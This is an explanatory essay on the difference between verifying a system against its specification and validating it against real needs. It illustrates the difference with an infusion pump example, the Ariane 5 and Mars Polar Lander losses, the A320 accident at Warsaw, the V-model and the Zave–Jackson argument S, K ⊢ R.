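Users often can't say what they need. FDA warns that a participant may make several errors in a trial, notice none of them and have no complaints in the interview afterwards. Others explain their mistakes in ways that don't help. So FDA wants observers to watch people work and won't accept interviews as a substitute. Even an observer sees only the tasks that somebody thought to include. Tartal's imaginary team, for example, nearly overlooked the sea.

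Stakeholders also disagree. In one of FDA's examples, people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know the infection risk, but say "that's just not how I do it". The manufacturer wants a clean puncture, while the users want a quick one. FDA would accept the remaining risk because a new design probably wouldn't change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger. Accepting the risk is reasonable, but no measurement of the meter could have settled whether to do so.

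Testing in realistic settings is expensive, and cheaper settings can give misleading results. FDA doubts that a trial of a home dialysis machine in a conference room would show how people use it at home, and considers some aspects of a prosthetic limb impossible to test under simulated conditions. A clinical study is closer to real use, but its participants usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. People also behave differently when they know they are in a trial. In one FDA example, a participant doesn't check a component's expiry date because he assumes the organisers wouldn't give him an expired one. The manufacturer may dismiss that error as caused by the test. If it has to dismiss many errors this way, the trial was probably too artificial, and FDA suggests that the manufacturer may need to run another.

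A validation result holds only for the setting it came from. The FDA generally wants participants who live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ abroad. Faisandier and Adcock warn that a result can stop being valid when the environment changes, and advise engineers to treat no result as definitive until the complete system is running in its real environment. Engineers who reuse proven equipment are especially likely to forget this, because they have good evidence from the old setting.

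### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck et al., 1996), traced the loss to a unit the project had reused almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked.

The unit was the inertial reference system, which calculates a rocket's movements and the direction it is pointing. Before launch, part of its software aligns the sensors. On Ariane 4 this software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let staff restart a countdown that had stopped in the last few seconds without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would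 have the same software, presumably because engineers were reluctant to change something that worked.

The software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not get that high. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after the main engine received its ignition command, the number exceeded the limit. Engineers had earlier identified seven variables at risk of such an error. To limit the computer's workload, they protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

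The unit treated the error as a breakdown and shut down. Its backup, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data to the flight computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

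The supplier had followed its specification, which required the processor to stop after any error of this kind. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that document. Engineers tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what they expected Ariane 5 to demand, but nobody ran it through an Ariane 5 countdown and flight, because verification against the specification did not require it.

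The project also simulated complete flights on the ground, with much of the real equipment connected. Engineers had planned to include the inertial units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They considered the units already qualified and doubted that artificial signals could be precise enough to test the rocket's navigation. They also needed a model to simulate breakdowns. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid. It still thought there was "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit, because a system test should check the whole system for its particular application. Like the Hubble board, it would have preferred a less accurate test to none.

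This was a programming error, and protecting one more variable would have saved the rocket. The board blamed design errors as well as specification errors. But the engineers left the variable unprotected because of an assumption about flight conditions that they never checked against Ariane 5's trajectory. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 did not meet Snoderly and Faisandier's condition for relying on similarity, that the new environment be no harsher than the old one.

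After the accident, investigators ran the inertial unit's software on a computer using trajectory data from the lost flight, and it failed in the same way. The board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency committed to switching off the alignment software after lift-off, using real equipment in system tests wherever possible, and testing the inertial units' electronics with real trajectories.

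## Where each check sits in the V-model

Ariane 5's engineers could have checked the inertial software against the new trajectory while writing its specification, or later with the real unit in a ground simulation. Teams often plan what to check, and when, with a diagram called the V-model. The left arm of the V shows engineers breaking a need down into increasingly detailed specifications. The right arm goes back up as they assemble and check the parts, ending with the finished system in use.

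### The infusion pump on the V

In the NASA text *Management Issues in Systems Engineering*, Shishko and Chamberlain describe breaking down a complex system as a divide-and-conquer strategy. Engineers keep splitting the system into simpler pieces until each one is simple enough to deal with.

For the infusion pump, the hospital's requirement that a nurse must know within a minute if the flow stops is at the top of the left arm. Below it is the pump's own specification, which requires a 65-decibel alarm within five seconds. The manufacturer then divides the pump into subsystems, each with its own specification. The flow sensor must report a stop within four seconds, and the alarm unit must sound within one second of the report, for a total of five seconds. The alarm unit must also reach 72 decibels at one metre on the bench, because the designers expect the pump's case to reduce the sound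 by up to 7 decibels. Below the subsystems are the designs of single components, such as a loudspeaker that produces 72 decibels when driven at two volts.

At the bottom of the V the factory makes or buys the parts. Engineers then work upwards, starting with the smallest.

| Level | Left arm: what engineers write | Right arm: what engineers check |
|---|---|---|
| Ward | A nurse must know within a minute | Night-shift trial: nobody at the station would hear the alarm |
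| Pump | 65 decibels at one metre, within five seconds of the flow stopping | Closed pump: 68 decibels after three seconds |
| Alarm unit | 72 decibels at one metre without the case, within one second of the sensor's report | Assembled unit: 75 decibels after half a second |
| Loudspeaker | 72 decibels at one metre when driven at two volts | Loudspeaker alone: 76 decibels |

In each row, the check on the right is made against the entry on the left. Engineers usually call the checks, from bottom to top, component, integration, system and acceptance checks. The pump passes the lower three, which are verification, and would fail the trial on the ward, which is validation.

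Engineers work up the right arm one level at a time so that they can find the cause of a failure. If they assembled a pump from unchecked parts and measured 50 decibels, they would not know whether the fault lay in the loudspeaker, the amplifier or the case. Faisandier and Adcock consider a single overall check of a complex system impossible for this reason. They want engineers to check each element, and correct it if necessary, before building it into a larger one. They also want some final checks at each level to make sure that assembly has not damaged something that worked at a lower level.

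### From software to whole systems

The V is older than its use in systems engineering. Halligan, in *Description of the Wedge Model*, thinks NASA may have defined it in the 1960s, and finds it in Boehm's 1979 conference paper and in a 1986 article by Paul Rook on controlling software projects. Kevin Forsberg and Hal Mooz applied it to whole systems in a paper for a 1991 joint conference of INCOSE and the American Society for Engineering Management. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model* (2024) still uses their description, in which the technical side of a project starts with user needs at the upper left and ends with a "User-validated system" at the upper right.

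The German government has a standard called the V-Modell, which its defence ministry commissioned in the 1980s and civilian federal agencies adopted in 1992. It sets out how to run a whole project, including who produces which documents, so a German engineer who mentions the V-Modell may mean this standard and not just the V-shaped diagram.

### Validation on the left arm

Many people who use the V put validation only in the last box, at the upper right. Forsberg and Mooz's description is easy to read that way, and Shishko and Chamberlain schedule system validation after engineers have verified the whole system. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* associates validation with the right side of the V, where it can catch poorly derived requirements. But engineers derive requirements on the left side, so if they wait until the last box to validate, they discover that a requirement was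 poorly derived only after the product is built.

The last box in the V is still necessary, since nobody can try out a finished pump before it exists. Faisandier and Adcock call this check "final validation" and list waiting until then to validate as a major pitfall. They describe validation as running alongside the definition and building of a system, and say it may begin with the stakeholders' needs.

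*Vee Life Cycle Model*, a later account by Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, agrees. It draws a two-headed vertical arrow on the V, and the upward direction stands for "in-process validation", which means going back to the users throughout development. On a hardware project this might mean frequent reviews and an on-site customer representative. In agile software development, where teams work in short cycles, the representative joins the team.

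Requirements validation comes first, at the upper left of the V. Faisandier and Adcock distinguish validating a stakeholder requirement from validating a system requirement. The hospital's sentence is a stakeholder requirement, so the engineer asks whether it is complete and reflects what people there expect. A nurse might reply that one minute is too long for some drugs. The 65 decibels is a system requirement, so the engineer asks whether the figure correctly translates the hospital's sentence into the supplier's language. That check should include asking how far away the nurses are.

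Projects usually hold a formal requirements review before detailed design starts, and Fairley and colleagues expect it to both verify and validate the requirements. Halligan considers such reviews good for catching analysts' mistakes but not very effective as validation, most of which he expects to happen earlier, while analysts are working out the requirements. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) described a kind of review that would support Halligan's view, in which reviewers receive a huge stack of paper at nine in the morning and have to find and resolve every problem by half past five. Boehm wanted reviewers to have the specification a week to a month beforehand. He also wanted teams to draft the user's manual early in design, so that users could learn in their own terms what the system would do for them day to day.

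Prototypes serve the same purpose, and language models are making some of them cheaper. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (Kolthoff, 2026) presents tools that turn written requirements into mock-ups of an app's screens, which stakeholders can discuss with analysts. It also presents an agent that verifies an application by operating it to check whether it meets the written requirements. Validation still depends on the stakeholders, who may notice that something is missing from a mock-up that matches every requirement.

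A design review can also be validation, depending on who attends. If only engineers attend, they compare the design with the requirements, which is verification. Halligan counts the review as design validation only if stakeholders take part, because they can notice that the design would not meet their needs. Suppose a nurse sees in the drawings that the loudspeaker faces the wall behind the bed. The design may still comply with the specification, in which case the engineers have to correct the specification too. Halligan thinks invalid designs usually result from invalid requirements, so he treats design reviews as another chance to validate requirements.

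### How the label depends on the level

Halligan's Wedge Model is a more elaborate V, in which engineers can both verify and validate items on either arm. Each check appears as an arrow from the item to its reference, red for verification and blue for validation.

One of Halligan's examples is an aircraft engine. Engineers verify the engine by testing it against its requirements, and validate it by finding out whether it satisfies the need for it, most commonly in a flight test. That need comes from the larger system the engine belongs to. Because a new engine could crash the aircraft in a flight test, Halligan suggests first running it on the ground, with the rest of the aircraft partly real and partly simulated. Ariane 5's engineers gave up this kind of check when they replaced the real inertial units with software models.

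The same applies inside the infusion pump. Suppose that after the alarm unit passes at 75 decibels, the designers choose a thicker case that reduces the sound by 12 decibels instead of 7. The unit still meets its specification of 72, so its verification stands. An engineer then fits it into the new case and measures only 63 decibels outside. Her measurement is a verification of the pump, which fails because its specification requires 65. It is also a validation of the alarm unit, which fails because it does not do what the pump needs.

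The 65-decibel line is therefore a specification to the pump's engineers but a statement of the need to the team that makes the alarm unit. Teams that don't realise this can argue about whether a test counts as verification even when they agree on what happened in it.

Validation against the next level up can miss errors made at higher levels, however. If the designers go back to the thinner case, the alarm unit gives the pump the 68 decibels it needs, and the unit's makers can correctly report that they have validated it. But the 65-decibel figure was wrong for the ward. A whole chain of teams could validate their parts this way without anyone learning that the nurses can't hear the alarm. Halligan draws validation arrows only to the nearest level, where the check is most common, but notes that validation can span any number of levels. The makers of the alarm unit could, for example, try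 it in a ward at night before the rest of the pump exists.

### What late errors cost

The usual argument for checking early is that mistakes become more expensive to fix as a project goes on. Boehm thought the most important message about reliable software was to "get the errors out early". He reported that on large projects, people make most of their errors before they start coding. His graph, based on data from TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs, shows the cost of fixing an error rising steeply with each phase it goes uncorrected, though less steeply for small projects.

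In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004), NASA researchers Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues later estimated the cost of fixing requirements errors in spacecraft and similar systems. They used three methods, including a bottom-up estimate and a calculation for a hypothetical project. They estimated that an error costing one unit to fix during the requirements phase would cost 21 to 78 units during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system was in operation. The last range is too wide for a manager to predict the cost of any particular mistake.

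*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) analysed the largest set of actual records and found a different pattern. The records came from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The developers used the Team Software Process, a Carnegie Mellon University method in which they log their working time and defects, review their own work against checklists and inspect one another's. The researchers divided the time spent on each reviewing or testing task by the number of defects it removed to get the working time per defect, grouped by the phases in which developers introduced and fixed the defect.

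Defects from the requirements phase took a median of 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review. The table below gives the later medians as multiples of that figure, beside the NASA estimates.

| When the team fixes a requirements error | NASA estimates (Stecklein and colleagues) | Median in 171 projects (Menzies and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
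| Building or coding | 7 to 16 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Integration and system testing | 21 to 78 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | Not measured |

Even the rise to 2.5, or 33 minutes, was not statistically distinguishable from no rise, because fixing times varied so much within each group. Among the combinations of phases the researchers compared, the only statistically significant increase was a threefold rise for mistakes made in planning and fixed in unit testing. A median doesn't show how long the slowest fixes took, so the researchers also looked at the time that only one defect in ten exceeded. For requirements errors, that time also tripled, from 42 minutes in requirements review to 126 in system testing.

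They also traced the old figures, and nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related works. The data behind those figures are no longer available. They particularly criticized a table in the NASA paper that lists nine earlier "studies" of error costs, judging that only Boehm's book had real project data behind it. Four of the other entries were fictitious examples. Still, of 11 common claims about software that the researchers put to small groups of practitioners, the claim that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early drew the most agreement.

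This result may not hold everywhere, because the projects were mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and all used a method designed to catch mistakes early. Menzies and colleagues do not claim that it applies more widely, and suggest that the cost of fixing errors may still rise steeply with delay in very large systems or in architecture that is hard to change. The other evidence they review is mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but did not publish their data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

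The most important limitation for validation is that the researchers have no data from after delivery. They also left out any combination of phases with fewer than 30 defects, so they have no figure for requirements errors that lasted until acceptance testing, when users try the system. Validation exists to catch those errors. The ten types of defect in the projects' logs include syntax, interfaces and timing, but none covers a feature that works as specified and is no use to anyone.

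Boehm's evidence does not isolate such mistakes either. He counted any early search for errors as "continuous validation", and one of his best examples was a program that compared parts of a software design with one another. It found over 50 significant inconsistencies for less than $30 of computer time. That is a good argument for early verification, but the program could not have detected that the design solved the wrong problem.

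The repair time that early checking saves depends heavily on how much longer errors take to fix later. A requirements review might take 40 person-hours and find five errors, each of which takes an hour to fix immediately. If each would have taken 2.5 hours to fix during testing, the review saves 7.5 hours of repairs, which is less time than the review took. If each would have taken 50 hours, it saves 245. For a small web application the lower figure is probably nearer, and a team that delays some checks may lose little. For the pump, the repair time depends largely on what needs changing. The manufacturer can raise the volume in software if the loudspeaker has some power to spare, but otherwise somebody has to open every pump sold.

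Repair costs also leave out the damage an error does before anyone repairs it. A study of repair times would have recorded Ariane 5's programming error as quick to fix, because the repair was a small change even in the last month, but the error destroyed the rocket. The data from the 171 projects doesn't affect this argument for early validation, which is strongest where a failure in use can hurt people or destroy something expensive, and where a trial in real conditions comes late or can't happen.

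### One pass or several

Critics of the V object that it implies a single pass, in which a team finishes specifying before it starts checking. Analysts at STAT COE, a centre for test methods at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, argue that separating the work on the left arm from the work on the right affects when risks become evident. For the pump, a team that went through the V only once would not show nurses an alarm until the design was complete and the factory was ready to start.

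Halligan replies that this misreads the diagram. In his view, the V represents the products of design and assembly and has almost nothing to do with how the developers arrived at them. The order it does impose mostly concerns when things finish. For example, a team has to finish the engine before the propulsion system, but it can start both at once.

The critics have a point. Fairley and colleagues, including Forsberg, one of the V's originators, present it as the main example of a process that is "pre-specified and sequential". They add that teams repeat many of the activities, and that early models and prototypes may lead a project to develop its system in increments. But a project manager who treats the V as a schedule is still following their description.

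Repeating the V is better than reinterpreting it. Halligan's Wedge Model does this by adding a third dimension for successive builds, which are versions of the system that may go to users or only help engineers reduce a risk. Each build has its own requirements, design and implementation, any of which the team can verify and validate. Managers decide which checks are worth repeating on each build.

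The pump's first build could be an old pump with a new loudspeaker taped to it, which a nurse tries on the ward for one night. The manufacturer would learn about the corridor and the door before designing a case. A second build could put the real alarm unit in a prototype case, and a third could be a pump from the production line. The first trial would not show whether the case muffles the sound, so the team would have to repeat the ward trial with the later builds.

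Boehm was already recommending incremental development in 1983, to reduce risk and get something useful working early. He cited an experiment in which a mix of specifying and prototyping did better than either alone. Software teams can now release a new build in a day, so a quick trial with users may be cheaper for them than a long requirements review. A company that makes pumps has to pay for tooling and parts with each build, so it has more reason to ask a nurse about the 65 decibels while the figure is still only in a document.

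## How a gap opens between specification and need

A nurse can object to the 65-decibel figure while it is still in a document, but only if someone tells her what it is for. The pump's designers believed that an alarm that loud would alert a nurse within a minute of the pump stopping. Their belief depended on facts about the ward that nobody wrote down, such as how far away the nurses sit. In the 1990s the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave argued that engineers should write such facts down, and worked out where they belong in the reasoning that connects a specification with a requirement.

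### The argument from specification to requirement

Jackson separated the machine that developers build from the part of the world it has to affect. He calls that part the application domain in his 1995 book, excerpted in Verhoeff's *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson* (2003). Zave and Jackson call it the environment in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). For the infusion pump, the environment includes the patient, the drug line, the corridor and the nurses.

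A requirement describes a relationship in the environment that people want to bring about. The hospital's requirement concerns a drug that stops flowing and a nurse who knows about it, both outside the machine. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson treats a specification as a requirement with extra restrictions. A specification may refer only to things the machine and the environment share, such as the flow in the line or the sound of the alarm. It may constrain only what the machine controls, so it can require a sound but not a nurse's attention. The machine must also be able to comply without knowing the future, which rules out requiring an alarm to start five seconds before a line kinks.

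These restrictions make a specification buildable, but they also remove the nurse from it. To connect the specification back to the requirement, the engineer needs statements about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout based on the 1997 article, separates such statements from requirements by grammatical mood. Indicative statements describe the world as it is, and optative statements describe it as people would like it to be. "A nurse is always within ten metres" could be either. If a hospital manager means it as a wish and a designer reads it as a fact, the designer will be working from a false assumption.

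Zave and Jackson wrote the whole argument in one line:

S, K ⊢ R

S is the specification, K is what the engineers assume about the environment, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from the statements on its left. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". For the pump, the three parts are:

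| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| S | If the flow stops, the pump sounds an alarm of at least 65 decibels at one metre within 5 seconds |
| K | Whenever such an alarm sounds, a nurse notices it within 55 seconds |
| R | If the flow stops, a nurse knows within 60 seconds |

The reasoning is valid, since 5 and 55 make 60. But K is false on this ward, so R can be false even though S is true.

Verifying the pump shows that S is true. It provides no evidence about K, because a sound meter gives the same reading whether or not a nurse is nearby, and it doesn't show that R expresses what the hospital needs. Someone has to check K by going to the ward, and R by talking to the people who work there. A night trial on the ward tests S and K together, since the result depends on whether a nurse notices the alarm in time. A successful trial can therefore make up for an assumption that nobody wrote down,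 but only for that ward and conditions like those of that night.

An argument of this form is also valid, but useless, when its premises contradict each other, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. If one engineer writes that a nurse is always at the station and another writes that the station is empty during drug rounds, they can "prove" that the pump meets any requirement. Engineers therefore have to check that S and K are consistent before they rely on the proof.

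A practical objection is that K can never be complete. The pump's designers also assume that the nurses can hear, that the ward has air to carry the sound, and that the loudspeaker is uncovered. Engineers are least likely to list the assumptions they don't know they are making. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, pairs arguments like the one above, which he calls satisfaction arguments, with deliberate questioning of the requirements and assumptions. The questioning helps because a nurse who has never designed a pump can still see that the second row of the table is wrong. But if neither she nor the designers have thought of an assumption, only use in realistic conditions is likely to reveal it.

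### Jackson's thrust reversers

Jackson's best-known example is an airliner's thrust reversers, which direct some of an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If the reversers deployed in flight, the pilots could lose control, so the requirement is that reverse thrust should be available only when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Software cannot directly sense that an aircraft is on a runway. In Jackson's example, it instead uses electrical pulses that sensors send when the wheels turn. Let A mean that reverse thrust is available, M that the aircraft is moving on the runway, W that the wheels are turning, and P that the software is receiving pulses. The double arrow below means "if and only if".

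| Part | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R | A ↔ M | Reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway |
| K | W ↔ M | The wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway |
| K | P ↔ W | The software receives pulses exactly when the wheels turn |
| S | A ↔ P | The software makes reverse thrust available exactly when it receives pulses |

By S, reverse thrust is available exactly when there are pulses. By the second line of K, there are pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and by the first line, the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. So reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is R.

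On a wet runway a tyre can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without turning. The aircraft is then moving along the runway (M is true), but its wheels are not turning (W is false). Without wheel pulses, the software withholds reverse thrust when the pilots need it, as the specification S requires. A tester who checked the software's response to pulses would find nothing wrong, however often she repeated the test.

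The same line of K can also fail just after take-off, when the wheels are still spinning. W is then true and M is false, so the software would make reverse thrust available in the air. A designer who notices this has good reason to look for a different sign that the aircraft is on the ground, such as the weight on its landing gear. The engineers of the Airbus A320 used weight on the landing gear, but their assumption also failed.

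### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the 64 passengers and one of the six crew died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the conditions under which each braking system could work.

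The reversers could deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, regardless of wheel speed. Compressing them took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each leg. The ground spoilers, panels on top of the wings that reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, could deploy if either both shock absorbers were compressed or the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes depended only on how wheel speed compared with a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

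With C for "both shock absorbers are compressed", the argument for the reversers was:

| Part | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R | A ↔ M | Reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway |
| K | C ↔ M | Both shock absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway |
| S | A ↔ C | The aircraft makes reverse thrust available exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed |

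Assumption K combines two claims. The first, that the aircraft is on the runway whenever both shock absorbers are compressed, protects against reverse thrust in flight, and it held. The second, that both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the runway, was false for nine seconds at Warsaw.

Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, on the approach. The crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. Meanwhile a weather front was crossing the airport, and the wind that the tower had reported from the side had become a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown. The manual's limit was 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right leg touched first. The wings were still producing so much lift at that speed that the left shock absorber did not compress enough until the aircraft had slowed down. The flight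 recorder gave this sequence:

| Time | Distance past the start of the runway | Speed over the ground | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right leg touches the runway |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left shock absorber compresses |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully deployed |
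| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the end of the runway |

When the right leg touched down, the crew wrongly thought that both legs were down. The pilot pressed the brakes, found that they were not working and asked his colleague to help. The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the systems started to work when their conditions were met. The crew had no way to override those conditions.

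Aquaplaning, as in Jackson's example where the wheels slide on water and never turn, may have contributed to the delay of the spoilers in the accident. It cannot explain why the reversers were late, because they did not depend on the wheels. A wheel rolling freely at the aircraft's speed would have been turning more than twice as fast as the 72 knots required, so the wheels on at least one side were not rolling freely. The left wheels may have been off the ground, touching it too lightly to grip, or sliding on water. The commission thought that aquaplaning probably began at the start of the rollout. It certainly made braking worse later, and deceleration fell by about 30% over the last 180 metres of runway.

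The spoilers are meant to put weight on the wheels, but one of the conditions for deploying them was that the wheels already had weight on them. The designers had allowed for this with the alternative condition on wheel speed. At Warsaw, neither condition held when the aircraft first touched down.

The delay caused by the false assumption mattered, but the crew had also landed too far along the runway and too fast for the conditions. They were moving at 84 metres per second when they selected reverse thrust, and the commission measured an average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared during the rollout. At that rate they would have needed 84² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,700 metres, to stop, and they had about 1,690 metres left. If every system had responded immediately, they might have stopped almost exactly at the end of the runway, or hit the embankment slowly. The commission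 named the crew's decisions as the cause, noting that they could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. It added that the design had limited their use of the brakes, and that the manual did not state how much extra runway the higher speed would need.

A critic could also blame the requirement, because it does not define "on the runway". For nine seconds after the aircraft's right wheels touched the runway, its left landing gear carried too little weight to count under the designers' rule, so the rule treated the aircraft as still flying. The crew treated it as landed, and for the last six of those seconds its nose wheel was down as well. Which interpretation was right depends on whether reverse thrust during a bounce is more dangerous than running out of runway, and sensor readings cannot determine that.

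The commission asked the manufacturer to study whether pilots could be given an emergency override. An override would replace the assumption about shock absorbers with the assumption that pilots will use it only on the ground. It would probably have helped at Warsaw, where the crew wanted to brake. But on another flight, a pilot who wrongly believes that the plane has landed could deploy the reversers in the air.

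### Where else the argument can fail

At Warsaw an assumption was false. A false assumption also led to the loss of Ariane 5, whose engineers relied on a limit that had held for Ariane 4. Other parts of the argument can also fail, and the table lists five causes, with an example of each from the pump.

| Cause | What is wrong in the argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement misstates the need | R | The nurse knows that the pump has stopped, but is too busy to come |
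| An assumption is false | K | No nurse is close enough to hear the alarm |
| Engineers lose a condition when they divide a requirement among parts | S for one part is incomplete | The pump must detect any stop in the flow, but the sensor's specification mentions only blocked lines, not empty bags |
| Parts meet their specifications but interact badly | The parts' specifications do not add up to S for the whole | The battery circuit saves power by lowering the voltage to the loudspeaker |
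| The need changes | R was right and no longer is | The hospital moves its nurses to a central desk on another floor |

A misstated requirement is the hardest of these to detect from inside the project, because S and K can still be true and the proof valid. A nurse covering two wards at night may hear the alarm within ten seconds but be unable to leave another patient for ten minutes. The pump then satisfies the hospital's requirement, but the patient still goes without the drug.

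The engineer could have found this by asking why the nurse needs to know. The answer is a wider requirement, that no patient should go without the drug for more than a few minutes. The hospital's original requirement then becomes S in a new argument, and K becomes the assumption that a nurse who knows about a stopped pump is free to deal with it. Halligan's Wedge Model shows the same shift of levels. An engineer can repeat the question until she reaches something the hospital wants for its own sake, though in practice she stops when the manufacturer can do nothing more about the answer.

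### Mars Polar Lander

When engineers divide a requirement among parts, they rewrite it several times, and each rewrite can drop something. Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999 as it descended towards Mars, is a well-documented case. A board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the project, investigated the loss. Albee, Battel and colleagues (2000), in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander*, describe a project with very little money. The lander and a companion orbiter together cost about as much to develop and launch as one earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder.

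The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot touched the ground. The software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. It also had to ignore false signals, because stopping the engines early would drop the lander. The full text of the board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, sets the system requirements beside the software requirements that engineers derived from them:

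| What the system had to do | What the software specification required |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
| Not use the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | Nothing |
| Test each sensor before using it, and ignore any that had failed | When touchdown detection starts, mark a sensor as bad if it signals touchdown twice in a row |
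| Decide that the lander had touched down after two successive signals from one sensor | The same, counting only good sensors |

The clause about altitude was meant to protect against failed sensors and brief false signals, but it mentioned neither. Someone who read only the software specification could not have known that such signals were expected.

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor falsely signal touchdown for 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read the sensor every 10 milliseconds and registered touchdown after two positive readings in a row. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two, and one shorter than 10 never did. Between those lengths it depended on timing, and a 12-millisecond signal had about a one in five chance of producing two.

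If a leg's shaking triggered its touchdown sensor, the software stored the value "true" for that leg and never cleared it. By the time the lander reached 40 metres, the leg had stopped shaking and the sensor correctly showed no contact, so the software marked the sensor as good. The software was designed to shut down the engines if a leg had touched down, its sensor was good and the lander was below 40 metres. Because the stored value still indicated a touchdown, all three conditions were met. The software would have shut down the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour. Engineers fixed the fault on the next lander, planned for 2001, by adding a line that reset the stored value before each check.

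In the notation above, R is the requirement that the engines keep running until the lander touches the ground, and K should have included the fact that unfolding legs produce false signals. With that fact in K, the software specification does not imply R. Someone with the sensor results and both sets of requirements could have seen this without running any test, but the people who had them were in different groups. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers met to go through the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.

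JPL's board thought that a test of the missing clause could have caught the error, and it probably would have, but the clause was also vague. Above 40 metres the software only stored a reading, without shutting down the engines, and a tester could reasonably have decided that storing a reading was not "using" it. A specification that required the software to ignore any touchdown signal received while the legs were unfolding would have ruled out that interpretation.

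### Tests that passed

The lander's software passed its tests because testers had based the tests on the written software requirements. One test simulated a sensor stuck in the "touchdown" position. The software marked the sensor as bad, ignored it, and shut the engines down correctly when the other legs touched the ground. The result gave the engineers some confidence in the code, but nobody simulated a sensor that signalled briefly and then recovered.

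Another test came close to finding the fault by accident. On 4 June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs of the real lander with the touchdown software running, and technicians then pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing. The software registered nothing either time, because an error in a wiring drawing had led to the sensors being connected wrongly. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed the feet up again, and the software detected a touchdown. This tested only the wiring, and they did not repeat the unfolding, which was the step that could have produced the false signal. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which reviewed NASA's Mars missions after the losses, noted this omission and the lack of a software requirement to clear false signals.

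The fault came to light when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early. He let go, but the engines shut down anyway. Engineers later unfolded the lander's legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber, in conditions closer to those on Mars. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines.

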